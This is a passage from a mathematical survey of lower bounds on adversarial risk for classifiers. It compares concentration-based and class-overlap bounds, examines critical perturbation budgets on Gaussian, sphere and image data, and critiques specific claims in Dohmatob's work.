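His new formula also matches inputs of opposite classes, but only if they are within ε of each other, because its attacker replaces one input with the other instead of moving both to the midpoint. This makes his bound weaker than the exact one. For the ten inputs on a line with a budget of 0.5, his bound is zero, while the exact limit is 20%.

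He then looks for bounds that require no matching. Suppose at most a share α(t) of each class is further than t from the centre of that class, and the two centres are a distance d apart. If two inputs of opposite classes are each within (ε − d)/2 of their centres, they are within ε of each other. Every classifier's adversarial risk is therefore at least

½ − α((ε − d)/2) for ε ≥ d.

These bounds are informative only when the perturbation budget is very large. For 3,072 independent Gaussian pixels and an ℓ∞ attack, Dohmatob's estimate of α gives no information until the budget exceeds the distance between the centres by about 8.7σ.

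Pydi and Jog, like Dohmatob, also derive bounds from the transport distance between the two classes, but consider them often too loose for practical use. For two Gaussians with the same spread, the bound stays at zero until the perturbation budget reaches the size at which the exact risk is already one half.

### What each kind of bound can tell us

Bhagoji and colleagues claim that their bound has two advantages over the theorems of Mahloujifar and colleagues and of Dohmatob. It can be positive even when some classifier makes no ordinary errors, as in their MNIST experiments, and it holds at any perturbation budget instead of only above a critical one.

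The first advantage is real, but the second is smaller than it sounds. The overlap formula is valid at every budget, but it gives zero unless ε is large enough that some inputs of opposite classes lie within 2ε of each other. For images under ℓ∞ attacks, it gives zero at nearly all the budgets people study. The exact results for Gaussians, spheres and bit strings, by contrast, have no critical budget below which they fail.

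| | Bound from test error | Bound from class overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Information required | Error rate, and how quickly sets grow under the data distribution | Distribution of each class |
| Classifiers covered | Those with the given error rate | All |
| Budgets covered | Above a critical budget in the general theorems, all budgets in the exact results | All, but often with a value of zero |
| Classifier with no errors | No information | Can be positive |
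| Classes far apart | Same bound as for classes close together | Zero |

The last row is also the basis of the main reply in defense of the concentration bound. When the classes are far apart, the overlap bound allows that a robust classifier may exist, but it doesn't show whether a particular trained classifier is robust. The concentration bound applies to the trained classifier itself and requires no model of how the classes overlap.

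The bounds from class overlap and from test error can differ widely, as they do for the two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, with radii 1 and 1.3. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.14, no point is within reach of both spheres, so the lowest possible risk is zero. But in 500 dimensions, any classifier with 1% error on the inner sphere has an adversarial risk of at least 79% there. At a budget of 0.15, the attacker can move each inner point outwards and the matching outer point inwards until they meet, and the lowest possible risk jumps to 50%.

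The disagreement is partly about what counts as an attack. Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial risk, so no positive lower bound can hold for every classifier. The overlap bounds are positive because, under their definition, any failure to recover the original label is an error, even if the perturbed image is halfway between a 3 and a 7.

A positive overlap bound therefore shows that the budget is large enough to destroy information about the class. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest using the bound to decide whether a budget is large or small. This seems to be its best use for images, because it shows researchers when some error is unavoidable for any classifier.

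The bound of Fawzi and colleagues, which counts every change of prediction as a successful attack, fits in neither column of the table.

### Adversarial risk under a cap on ordinary risk

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study how adversarial risk depends on ordinary risk when the classes overlap. Their results rest on three main assumptions about the data:

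- The inputs fill the unit cube in d dimensions, with a density that is bounded above and stays above some positive constant everywhere.
- The probability η(x) that an input x belongs to class 1 varies smoothly. In the simplest case, a step of length t changes it by at most a constant times t^β.
- Few inputs are ambiguous. The probability that η(x) is within t of ½ is at most a constant times t^α.

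They measure excess risk, the amount by which a classifier's risk exceeds the lowest possible ordinary risk. They prove that, for every classifier, the adversarial excess risk is at most the sum of the ordinary excess risk and the probability that an input lies within ε of a point with a different predicted label, and at least half that sum.

Reducing one of these two quantities can increase the other wherever η crosses ½ and soon crosses back. A classifier can either follow the crossing, which creates a boundary and makes the inputs near it vulnerable, or ignore the crossing and make some ordinary errors. When αβ < 1, the best compromise leaves an adversarial excess risk of order ε^(β(1+α)/(1+β)) in the worst case, even if the learner knows the distribution exactly. If the smoothness differs between directions, the least smooth direction determines this excess risk.

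A cap on ordinary excess risk restricts the compromise, because a classifier that must be very accurate has to follow more of the small crossings. For β ≤ 1 and αβ < 1, Zhang and colleagues find three regimes. A loose cap does not affect the best adversarial rate. As the cap tightens, the adversarial excess risk rises, then levels off at order ε^(αβ).

In the worked example, d = 1, β = 1, α = ½ and the budget is 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. The best adversarial excess risk is of order n^(−3/8). If the classifier must also achieve the best possible rate for ordinary risk, the order rises to n^(−1/3). The ratio between the two is n^(1/24), which is only about 1.8 for a million examples.

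This seems to contradict Gilmer and colleagues, who concluded that reducing test error is the only way to make a classifier more robust on the two spheres, but the two results concern different data. The spheres are separated by a gap, so a classifier can remove all its errors and become robust. Zhang and colleagues assume that inputs fill the whole cube and that η is continuous, which rules out such a gap. Past a certain point, greater accuracy then requires a longer boundary with more inputs close to it. In the example of ten inputs on a line, removing the last ordinary errors likewise raises the adversarial risk from 20% to 40%.

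The theorem assumes that inputs fill the cube, so it is a poor model of photographs, which occupy a tiny part of it. The rates also assume a fixed, small dimension. With 784 pixels, β = 1 and α = ½, the part of the excess risk that comes from limited data is of order n^(−0.0019), which is still 0.97 after a million examples.

The theory is better suited to data with few features. Zhang and colleagues used 569 breast tumour cases to test a classifier based on it, with three measurements of the cell nuclei as features. Its test error averaged 6.4% over attack budgets from 0 to 0.08, compared with 6.8% for an adversarially trained neural network and 8.9% for the better of two nearest-neighbour methods.

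## How large the perturbation must be before the bound says anything

The general theorems give no bound beyond the ordinary error until the attacker's budget passes a threshold, the critical budget. Their relevance to adversarial examples depends on how large that threshold is. If half of all inputs lie a tiny distance from an error, an attacker can fool the classifier on those inputs with changes that nobody would notice. But if the critical budget is large enough to turn a 3 into an 8, the theorems improve on the ordinary error only for changes large enough to alter the correct label, which is a different problem.

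### Where the critical budget comes from

Many concentration inequalities limit the fraction of inputs that stay out of the attacker's reach in the form

Pr[x ∉ E^ε] ≤ K·exp(−ε²/C)/err,

where K and C depend on the data distribution. Every probability is at most 1, so the inequality is informative only if its right-hand side is below 1, which requires

ε > √(C·ln(K/err)).

The exponential shrinks as the budget grows, but dividing it by an error rate of 1% multiplies it by 100, so the budget must be large enough to offset that factor. Talagrand's inequality for n independent coordinates, which Mahloujifar and colleagues use, has K = 1 and C = n, so with 784 coordinates and the same error rate it gives no bound until the attacker can change more than 60 of them.

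Marton's inequality, on which Dohmatob's theorem rests, shows more directly what the threshold consists of:

ε ≤ σ√(2 ln(1/err)) + σ√(2 ln(1/acc_ε)),

where acc_ε is the accuracy under attack. If the budget is smaller than the first term, the inequality holds for any value of acc_ε and so gives no information. The first term is therefore the critical budget ε*. It limits the cost of transporting the whole distribution into the error set, so it is high when that set is small: 3.03σ for an error set with 1% of the probability, compared with 1.18σ for one with half of it.

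The two forms are closely related. Squaring Marton's inequality and using (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² gives

acc_ε ≤ exp(−ε²/(4σ²))/err,

which has the first form with K = 1 and C = 4σ². Its critical budget is √2 times as large, or 4.29σ for a 1% error. For n independent coordinates under Hamming distance, σ is √n/2, so 4σ² equals n and the result is Talagrand's inequality. This is why Marton's argument has a critical budget of about 42 changes for 784 coordinates, while Talagrand's inequality has one of 60. The gap between them comes from the algebra and tells us nothing about the data.

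### The thresholds compared on Gaussian data

The minimum adversarial risk is known exactly for Gaussian data, so we can see how far each general bound falls below it. The table assumes an ordinary error of 1%. "None" means the bound does not improve on that error.

| Budget | Exact inequality | Theorem using α(b) | Marton's bound | Form with division by err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 9% | none | none | none |
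| 2.33σ | 50% | none | none | none |
| 3.03σ | 76% | 76% | none | none |
| 4σ | 95% | 95% | 37% | none |
| 5σ | 99.6% | 99.6% | 85% | 81% |

The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues gives no bound until the perturbation budget b exceeds 2.33σ, where the concentration function α(b) falls below the error rate. Beyond that point, it gives the same bound as the exact inequality. This agreement is specific to Gaussian data, where half-spaces grow least among sets of any given probability. It also requires the exact α. With the usual estimate α(b) ≤ ½·exp(−b²/(2σ²)), the critical budget rises to 2.80σ and the bound at 4σ drops from 95% to 76%.

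Marton's bound rises above zero only at budgets where the true risk is at least 76%. At 4σ, the transport inequality T2 can give a better bound than Marton's 37%. Under T2, the average squared distance from an input to the error set is at most ε*². At most (3.03/4)² = 58% of inputs can therefore be more than 4σ from an error, so the risk at 4σ is at least 42%. Marton's bound is better at larger budgets, because its limit on the fraction of inputs farther than the budget from an error falls off like the tail of a Gaussian.

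Dohmatob claims in his abstract that an attack succeeds with high probability once perturbations are "slightly greater than the natural noise level". At 1% error, the perturbation budget must be three times the noise level before his theorem gives any bound, and 4.2 times before the guaranteed risk reaches one half. He also writes in the introduction that attacks succeed with high probability *below* the critical budget, where the theorem gives no such guarantee.

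### Dependence on the error rate

The critical budget grows very slowly as a classifier improves. The table gives it in units of σ, along with the budget at which the exact risk for Gaussian data reaches one half.

| Error rate | Exact risk reaches one half | Critical budget, Marton | Critical budget, division by err |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.03 | 4.29 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.72 | 5.26 |
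| One in a million | 4.75 | 5.26 | 7.43 |
| One in a trillion | 7.03 | 7.43 | 10.51 |

ε* is proportional to the square root of ln(1/err), so doubling it requires reducing the error rate to its fourth power, for example from 1% to one in 100 million. In 3,072 dimensions, ε* reaches the typical distance between two samples, about 78σ, only when the error rate falls to e^(−3,072), or about 10^(−1,334). If typical distances are the right comparison, then the threshold alone cannot make the theorem irrelevant to an imperfect classifier in high dimension.

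ε* is infinite at an error rate of zero, but a test set can't establish that a classifier has reached that point. Suppose a classifier makes 100 mistakes on 10,000 test inputs. Its true error rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%, which puts ε* between about 2.97σ and 3.11σ, so the uncertainty hardly matters. A classifier with no mistakes on the same test set could have any error rate from zero to about 0.03%, so ε* could be anything from 4.03σ upwards, including infinity. Applying the theorem requires a lower limit above zero on the error rate, which can't be obtained from a perfect test score.

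The slow growth also means that causing one particular mistake takes only a slightly larger perturbation than causing any mistake. Suppose a classifier's 1% error on some class is divided equally among nine wrong labels, so each wrong label covers 0.11% of the class. On Gaussian data, half of the class lies within 2.33σ of some error, and half lies within 3.06σ of an error with the label the attacker wants. The difference of 0.73σ does not depend on the dimension, so it shrinks relative to the distance between typical inputs as the dimension grows.

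Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove a related result for targeted attacks, which aim at a chosen wrong label. They extend the concentration function to sets of any size and assume that the region with the target label occupies enough of the input space. The extra perturbation needed to reach that region then becomes negligible as the dimension grows. In their experiments on images at several resolutions, targeted attacks needed only modestly larger perturbations than untargeted ones, and the gap narrowed as resolution rose. The images did not fit the theory's assumptions, so the experiments cannot confirm that concentration is the cause.

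### Whether the threshold lies in the data or in the proof

On Gaussian data, adversarial risk starts to rise as soon as the budget is above zero, so the threshold in Marton's bound is an artefact of the proof in that case. For other distributions the threshold is real, as an example with only two possible inputs shows.

Let the inputs be a distance D apart, with probabilities of 1% and 99%, and suppose the classifier gets only the rare one wrong. The adversarial risk stays at 1% until the budget reaches D, then jumps to 100%. Yet this distribution can satisfy the blowup property, which is the conclusion of Marton's lemma: for every set B of positive probability and every ε at least σ√(2 ln(1/P(B))),

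P(B^ε) ≥ 1 − exp(−(ε − σ√(2 ln(1/P(B))))²/(2σ²)).

Checking it takes two cases:

- If B is the rare input, the property requires nothing below 3.03σ. Just above that, it requires B^ε to have a probability only slightly above zero, and the rare input's own 1% is enough up to a budget of 3.17σ.
- If B is the common input, its enlargement has probability 99% at any budget below D. This is enough up to 3.17σ as well.

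The blowup property therefore holds if D is 3.17σ. The adversarial risk does not change until the budget reaches D, which is above the critical budget of 3.03σ. No proof that uses only this property can remove the threshold.

Assuming the transport inequality T1 does not help either. For two inputs, T1 reduces to an inequality about a biased coin, and the best constant in that inequality has a known formula. With probabilities of 1% and 99%, the formula gives σ = 0.327D, so the critical budget is 0.99D and the bound is uninformative over almost exactly the range of budgets where the risk is flat.

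The same thing happens in data with more than two possible inputs if each input in the example becomes a cluster. If 1% of a class consists of an unusual kind of image, well separated from the rest, and the classifier mislabels all of those images and no others, then a small perturbation of an ordinary image cannot reach an error. The blowup property can still hold with a σ comparable to the width of the gap between the clusters.

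Mathematicians had studied this limitation well before anyone applied it to classifiers. *Isoperimetric and Concentration Inequalities* (Emanuel Milman, 2009) compares two ways of describing how sets grow. An isoperimetric inequality describes how fast a set of any probability grows when it is first enlarged. Concentration inequalities cover only sets with at least half of the probability and "do not provide any information for small distances". Adding up the growth at each step turns an isoperimetric inequality into a concentration inequality. The reverse conversion fails if the distribution has gaps or "necks", which are low-probability regions connecting high-probability ones, because a set that ends at a neck can grow for some distance while gaining almost no probability.

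Milman's companion paper, *Properties of Isoperimetric, Functional and Transport-Entropy Inequalities Via Concentration* (2009), cites a result of Bobkov and Götze that transport inequalities for the average distance, such as T1, are equivalent to a form of concentration. This equivalence explains why T1 permits the two-point example.

### Why T2 forces growth at every budget

T2 is stronger and excludes gaps. In ordinary Euclidean space it also implies that an error set grows at every budget above zero. The derivation, leaving aside technical points about smoothness, is short:

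1. Take a bounded, smooth function f and let g be f minus its average. For small t, compare μ with the distribution whose density is 1 + tg times that of μ. The relative entropy is about t²·Var(f)/2, so T2 limits the transport distance to about σt·√Var(f).
2. Moving from μ to the new distribution changes the average of f by t·Var(f). To leading order, this change is at most the transport distance times √(E|∇f|²), where ∇f is the gradient of f. Hence Var(f) ≤ σ²·E|∇f|², which is known as a Poincaré inequality.
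3. Now let f(x) be the distance from x to the error set, capped at ε. Write F for the adversarial risk at budget ε. The slope of f is at most 1 on the region that the enlargement adds and zero elsewhere, so E|∇f|² is at most F − err.
4. Two independent inputs differ by ε in their values of f if one is an error and the other is out of reach. The variance of f is therefore at least ε²·err·(1 − F).

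Combining the last three steps and rearranging gives

F/(1 − F) ≥ (1 + ε²/σ²)·err/(1 − err).

In other words, a budget of ε multiplies the odds of an error by at least 1 + ε²/σ². Starting from 1%, this guarantees an adversarial risk of at least 2% at ε = σ and 5% at ε = 2σ. Applying the inequality twice, with half the budget each time, gives 10% at 3.03σ and 20% at 4σ. These figures are far below the exact ones for Gaussian data, but they show that T2 rules out any range of budgets over which the risk stays flat. Marton's proof loses this information when it applies the triangle inequality to whole sets.

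### Distributions with the full Gaussian growth rate

A stronger assumption removes the threshold completely. Write the density of the data as e^(−V), and suppose that V curves upwards by at least 1/σ² in every direction, as it does for a Gaussian whose widest standard deviation is σ. Distributions of this kind are strongly log-concave. An inequality of Bakry and Ledoux, which Milman discusses, implies that every set grows at least as fast as a half-space of the same probability under that Gaussian:

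F′(ε) ≥ φ(Φ⁻¹(F))/σ,

where φ is the standard normal density. The derivative of Φ⁻¹(F) with respect to ε is F′/φ(Φ⁻¹(F)), so it is at least 1/σ. Integrating from zero to ε gives

F(ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(err) + ε/σ),

the exact Gaussian bound, with no critical budget.

Dohmatob uses the same curvature condition, in a form that also covers curved spaces, to show that his main examples satisfy T2, including Gaussians with unequal spread and uniform distributions on spheres. For these distributions he could have used the stronger inequality directly, which gives a bound of 50% at 2.33σ, where his theorem gives no bound.

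His remaining examples also lack a real threshold. One is a log-concave density multiplied by a factor bounded between two positive constants, which can slow the growth of a set by at most a constant factor and so never stops it. The other is the output of a smooth generator, as in the model of Fawzi and colleagues, where any growth in the latent space carries over to the outputs. The threshold is therefore an artifact of the proof in every example on Dohmatob's list, though it may be real for data known only to be concentrated.

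Milman's theorems cover some of the cases in between. If V is convex, concentration implies a matching isoperimetric inequality, up to constants that do not depend on the dimension. Even very weak concentration then makes the probability of a small set grow, as the set expands, at a rate of at least c times that probability, for some constant c. The adversarial risk is therefore at least err·e^(cε) until it reaches one half, again with no threshold on ε.

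If V curves downwards by up to κ, Milman requires concentration strong enough to compensate, with α(r) falling at least as fast as exp(−δκr²) at large distances for some δ above ½. This condition is close to necessary, because for any δ below ½, Chen and Wang constructed a distribution on a half-line that meets the weaker condition but whose small sets do not grow at the Gaussian rate.

Nobody has a formula for V for photographs, so necks are hard to rule out. Even an accurate measurement of α would not show how quickly an error set of 1% grows at small budgets, because that depends on whether the errors fill a nearly isolated part of the data.

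### Two overlapping classes

Even with the threshold removed, whether a perturbation budget is small depends on the distance it is compared with. In 3,072 dimensions, 2.33σ is 3% of the typical distance between two Gaussian samples, but most of that distance comes from variation unrelated to class. The same budget can be a much larger fraction of the distance between classes.

For two equally common Gaussian classes with standard deviation σ and means 2m apart, the best classifier's adversarial risk at perturbation size ε is Φ((ε − m)/σ). This equals the lower bound from the Gaussian inequality, because the error set within each class is a half-space. An ordinary error of 1% requires m = 2.33σ, so the adversarial risk reaches one half at ε = 2.33σ.

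That budget moves an input from the centre of one class to the midpoint between the two, where both classes are equally likely. Marton's critical budget of 3.03σ moves the same input 0.71σ past the midpoint, where the other class is 27 times as likely. A person shown only the altered input would be right to choose the other label, which has a 96% probability at that point. In this task, Marton's bound starts to apply only once the attacker can change the most probable class of a typical input.

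The overlap bound of Bhagoji and colleagues gives the same risk, so for the best classifier the concentration argument adds nothing to it.

A perturbation can change each pixel very little and still make an input's class doubtful. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the error-region theorems as guaranteeing high adversarial risk even as the mean squared change per pixel shrinks to zero with growing dimension. The same is true of the two Gaussian classes. If the difference between their means is spread evenly over 3,072 pixels, changing each pixel by 0.042σ is enough to move a typical input to the midpoint. With more pixels, each would change less, but the class would be just as doubtful.

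The task that Dohmatob adapts from Tsipras and colleagues has the same difficulty. In its original form, one feature equals the true label 70% of the time and only the others are Gaussian, with mean η or −η depending on the label. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its accuracy is at most 7δ/3 when an attacker can change every feature by 2η. For a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy, that limit is 2.3%. However, a shift of 2η swaps the Gaussian features of the two classes, so only the 70% feature still carries information about the original label. The theorem therefore shows that highly accurate classifiers rely on information this attacker can reverse, but not that they fail on inputs whose class is still clear.

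This task also explains the size of Marton's threshold. Dohmatob uses the tail bound exp(−m²/(2σ²)), where m is again half the distance between the class means, to estimate the error of a classifier that averages the Gaussian features. By that estimate, guaranteeing 99% accuracy requires m = 3.03σ, which equals ε*. The true requirement is 2.33σ. The estimate is higher because it replaces the exact Gaussian tail with a simpler formula.

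Bounds that do not start from test error can have much larger thresholds. Dohmatob (2020) derives such a bound from how far each class spreads around its centre. For the two Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions under an ℓ2 attack, a typical input is about 55σ from its class centre. The bound stays at zero until the budget reaches about 115σ, although the exact risk is already one half at 2.33σ.

### Tasks where the threshold is small

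The example of two overlapping classes is unfavourable to the concentration argument because it uses the best possible classifier. All of that classifier's errors come from the overlap, so the distance to an error equals the distance to genuine ambiguity. An ordinary classifier also makes errors that a better one would avoid.

Suppose the Gaussian classes are further apart, so that the best possible error rate is one in a million and m is 4.75σ. If a trained classifier still gets 1% of each class wrong, half of each class lies within 2.33σ of an error. This is 49% of the distance from a class mean to the midpoint. If the best possible error rate is one in a trillion, the figure is 33%. In general the ratio is

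Φ⁻¹(1 − err)/Φ⁻¹(1 − err_best),

where err_best is the error rate of the best classifier. For Gaussian classes, then, a trained classifier is vulnerable to changes well short of the midpoint only if its error rate is far above the best possible one. Because of the slow growth of Φ⁻¹, "far above" means by many orders of magnitude.

The comparison favours the argument much more when the gap between classes stays fixed as the dimension grows. The two concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are 0.3 apart whatever the dimension, so perturbed points from the two classes can meet only once the budget reaches 0.15. The table gives the critical budgets for a classifier that mislabels 1% of the inner sphere.

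| Dimension | Exact risk reaches one half | Critical budget, Marton | Budget at which the classes can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| 3,072 | 0.042 | 0.055 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.0074 | 0.0096 | 0.15 |

In 100 dimensions, both critical budgets exceed 0.15. In 3,072 dimensions, an attacker can cause errors on half of the inner sphere's points with less than a third of the budget needed to make the classes meet. These attacks can also stay on the inner sphere, where every point belongs to the same class, so the errors are real at any budget. The critical budgets shrink as the dimension n grows because σ on a sphere of fixed radius is about 1/√n, while the gap between the spheres does not change.

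Every error on the spheres is avoidable because a perfect classifier exists, whereas the error rate in the overlapping Gaussians example is the lowest any classifier can achieve. A 1% test error can occur in either task, so test error alone is not enough to determine whether the critical budget is small compared with the distance to another class. For photographs, that comparison requires separate measurements of how quickly sets of images grow with perturbation size and how far an image must change before people would label it differently.

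## What the example space must satisfy

Calculating one of these bounds requires a value of σ or an estimate of the concentration function, and both depend on how the data are distributed. Dohmatob lists several conditions that guarantee the transport inequality T2 for a class and give its σ. Mahloujifar and colleagues add the case of independent coordinates under Hamming distance. We can see without any measurement that photographs fail some of these conditions.

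### Measurable enlargements

Adversarial risk is the probability of the enlarged error set, so that set must have a probability. Mahloujifar and colleagues define the enlargement as the set of points whose distance to the error set E is at most b, where the distance to E is the infimum of the distances to its points. This set is closed, and closed sets always have a probability.

The other common definition requires some point of E to lie within b. It differs only for points at a distance of exactly b from E that have no nearest point in E. For very irregular error sets, the enlargement it produces can fall outside the standard class of measurable sets. Neither issue matters in practice, because any increase in the budget, however small, covers the missing points, and there are only finitely many digital images of a given size, so every set of them has a probability.

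### Log-concavity with a curvature bound

A class with density e^(−V) is log-concave if V is convex, which rules out a second peak. Under the curvature condition described earlier, where V curves upwards by at least 1/σ² in every direction, the class also satisfies T2 with noise level σ. This condition covers Gaussians, including those restricted to a convex region.

The abstract of Dohmatob's paper mentions only log-concavity, which is not enough. Consider the density ½e^(−|x|) on a line, where V has no curvature away from zero. Restricting this distribution to x > r moves its mean from 0 to r + 1, so the transport distance is at least r + 1. The relative entropy is only r + 0.69. T2 would therefore require

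r + 1 ≤ σ√(2(r + 0.69)),

and for any σ this fails once r is large enough.

Without the curvature bound, the perturbation an attacker needs can grow much faster as the classifier improves. If the errors on this line are the points above some threshold, raising the risk to one half takes a perturbation of 2.8 standard deviations when the error rate is 1%, and 9.3 when it is one in a million. For a Gaussian, the figures are 2.33 and 4.75.

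The distribution of photographs in pixel space is not log-concave. At the midpoint between two points, a log-concave density is at least the geometric mean of its values at the two points. So if the density were log-concave, the pixel-by-pixel average of two likely photographs of dogs would also be likely. But that average looks like a double exposure, which hardly ever occurs among photographs of dogs. The distribution of handwritten digits is not log-concave either, since two 1s with different slants average to a grey cross.

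### Positive Ricci curvature

A class may instead lie on a curved surface inside the space of images. Where such a surface has positive Ricci curvature, paths that start side by side tend to draw together, as lines of longitude do between the equator and a pole. For data spread uniformly over a closed surface whose Ricci curvature is at least R everywhere, T2 holds with σ = 1/√R. If the data are not uniform, the sum of the Ricci curvature and the curvature of V must be at least 1/σ² in every direction.

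A k-dimensional sphere of radius r has Ricci curvature (k − 1)/r², so σ is r/√(k − 1). The dimension k is that of the surface, which can be far smaller than the number of pixels. Suppose a class of 3,072-pixel images lies on a 20-dimensional sphere of radius 10. Then σ is 2.3, and a budget of 2.33σ is 38% of the typical distance between two images. If the sphere used all 3,072 dimensions, a budget of 2.33σ would be 3% of that distance.

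The condition fails on surfaces with flat or saddle-shaped parts. Dohmatob mistakenly gives tori as an example of positive curvature in both the paper and his conference talk. A flat torus has zero Ricci curvature, and the inner side of a doughnut is saddle-shaped. Uniform data on a flat torus do satisfy T2, but for a different reason, which the talk also mentions. If independent components each satisfy T2 with the same σ, so does their combination, and a flat torus is a combination of independent circles.

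### Independent coordinates under Hamming distance

For inputs with independent coordinates, an attacker needs to change only about √n of the n coordinates, whatever distribution each one has. Random sensor noise fits the independence assumption reasonably well, but photographs do not, because the colour of one pixel is a good predictor of its neighbours' colours.

Dependence between pixels can increase the number of changes an attacker needs. In an image of 784 independent random bits, about 33 flips raise the risk from 1% to one half. Suppose instead that the image has 196 independent bits, each copied into a block of 2 by 2 pixels, and that all the errors are images of this kind. The attacker then needs to change about 16 bits, but each bit takes four pixels, so the total is about 65 pixels. With blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, the total is about 130, a sixth of the image. In general, copying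 each bit k times in an image of fixed size multiplies the required number of pixel changes by √k.

In the extreme case, where every pixel is a copy of a single bit, the only images are all black and all white, and moving from one to the other takes 784 changes. Dependence doesn't always weaken concentration this much, as the random orderings covered by Mahloujifar and colleagues show. Concentration depends on how many coordinates can vary more or less separately.

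### Smooth maps from a Gaussian

If a class is the output of a map that stretches distances by at most a factor L, and the map's inputs satisfy T2 with some noise level, then the class satisfies T2 with L times that noise level. This is the assumption that Fawzi and colleagues made about image generators. It also covers the uniform distribution on the unit cube, where the map that Shafahi and colleagues use has L = 1/√(2π), so σ is 0.40. (A slide from the talk gives the constant σ² as 2π, when the rule gives 1/(2π).)

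This condition is the most plausible one for photographs. A smooth generator can turn an object gradually without producing double exposures along the way, so the distribution of its images need not be log-concave. However, σ may be very large. Dohmatob notes that, for common activation functions, a network's L is at most the product of the largest factors by which its layers can stretch distances. If each of ten layers stretches distances by a factor of at most 2, L is at most 1,024, though it may be much lower. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) also point out in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* that such results describe the generator's images, which may differ from real ones.

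A smooth generator also cannot leave a clean gap between two groups of images. Suppose it produces two equally common groups a distance D apart, and only a share δ of its images fall between them. The latent vectors for the two groups must be at least D/L apart, and the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that

D/L ≤ 2Φ⁻¹((1 + δ)/2) ≈ 2.5δ.

If only 0.1% of the images fall in the gap, L must be at least 400 times D. The resulting σ is far larger than the distance between the groups, so the bound is useless.

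### Bounded perturbations and their cost

Real data might fit one of these models only approximately. The Holley–Stroock theorem covers a density that differs from a suitable one by a bounded factor. T2 still holds for such a density, but with a larger σ, which grows with the ratio M between the factor's largest and smallest values.

Dohmatob's version multiplies σ by M, but √M is enough. T2 implies the variance inequality Var(f) ≤ σ²·E|∇f|². Changing the density can raise the left side and lower the right side by a combined factor of at most M, so σ² needs to grow by a factor of M, and σ by √M. The same factor applies to log-Sobolev inequalities, which follow from the curvature conditions and imply T2.

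Even √M can be enormous. If we write the factor as e^(−u), then M is the exponential of the range of u, so small discrepancies in many pixels add up in the exponent. If the model's density can be off by 10% for each of 784 pixels, M is 1.1⁷⁸⁴, or about 10³², and σ grows by a factor of 10¹⁶. If the pixels are independent and each has its own separate correction, we can apply the theorem to one pixel at a time, and σ grows by only 5%. The theorem is therefore useful when the data are close to the model in a known, simple way, but if we know only that images are "roughly Gaussian", the theorem gives almost no useful bound.

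### The widest direction sets σ

Whichever condition supplies it, σ cannot be smaller than the standard deviation of the data in their widest direction. If f in the variance inequality is the position of x along that direction, its slope is 1, so its variance is at most σ². σ equals this standard deviation for a Gaussian but may be larger for other data.

This matters because data often vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, has a share s of the total variance. The total variance is then σ²/s, so the typical distance from an input to the mean is σ/√s. With 1% error, the attacker needs 2.33σ to reach half of the inputs in the worst case, and this exceeds the distance to the mean once

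s > 1/2.33² ≈ 18%.

| Share of the first component | Typical distance to the mean | 2.33σ as a share of that distance | Marton's critical budget (3.03σ) as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (even spread over 3,072 directions) | 55σ | 4% | 5% |
| 1% | 10σ | 23% | 30% |
| 5% | 4.5σ | 52% | 68% |
| 10% | 3.2σ | 74% | 96% |
| 18.5% | 2.3σ | 100% | 130% |
| 30% | 1.8σ | 127% | 166% |

A budget as large as the distance to the mean could replace a typical input with the average of all inputs, removing everything that distinguishes it. For more accurate classifiers, the budget reaches that size at a smaller share. With one error in a million, a share of 4.4% is enough.

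For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues placed a half-space across the direction of greatest variance, which allows a check that does not assume Gaussian data. The half-space contained 1% of the test images, and the average distance to it was 6.59. A pixel value between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most ½, so the typical distance from an image to the mean of all images is at most √(784/4) = 14. The distance to the half-space is therefore at least 47% of the distance to the mean, compared with 8% for data spread evenly over 784 directions. In a Gaussian model, 47% corresponds to a first component with 4% of the variance. The true share is probably higher, because many pixels are nearly always black, so the typical distance to the mean must be well below 14.

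Part of that variance comes from differences between digits, so σ is likely to be smaller for a single digit. But the total variance is likely to be smaller too, and the ratio between the two is what matters. For the critical budget to be small, the example space must have high dimension and its variance must be spread over many directions.

### The claim about ℓ∞ attacks

An ℓ∞ attacker can change each of p pixels by up to ε, which can add up to an ℓ2 distance of ε√p. Dohmatob concludes from this that the critical budget under ℓ∞ is ε*/√p instead of ε*. The conference version of the paper still contains this corollary, and the talk describes an "inherent vulnerability" to ℓ∞ perturbations of that order.

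The claim is false in general, and a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions provides a counterexample. If a classifier is wrong exactly when the first coordinate x₁ exceeds 2.33, its error is 1%. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε can move x₁ by at most ε, and moving the other coordinates doesn't affect the error. The adversarial risk is therefore Φ(−2.33 + ε), the same as under an ℓ2 attack with the same budget. According to the corollary, the critical budget is 0.055 and accuracy cannot exceed 1% at twice that budget, but the actual accuracy at 0.11 is 98.7%.

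The proof misuses the inequality ‖x‖₂ ≤ √p·‖x‖∞, which means that an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε has an ℓ2 length of at most ε√p. The proof needs the ℓ∞ attacker to be able to make every perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√p, but changing a single pixel by that amount would exceed the ℓ∞ limit of ε. The attacker can make every perturbation of ℓ2 length ε, so the bounds still hold with the original threshold ε*. Dohmatob's corollary is correct for ℓ1 attacks, where the threshold rises to ε*√p.

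Prescott and colleagues extended the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to ℓp distances with p of at least 2, including ℓ∞. For a standard Gaussian, their bound is Φ(Φ⁻¹(err) + ε) for every such p, and a half-space that depends on a single coordinate attains it, which confirms that there is no gain of √p. When the pixels are correlated, they divide ε by a matrix norm of the square root of the covariance, and they say it is generally hard to tell whether the resulting bound is attained.

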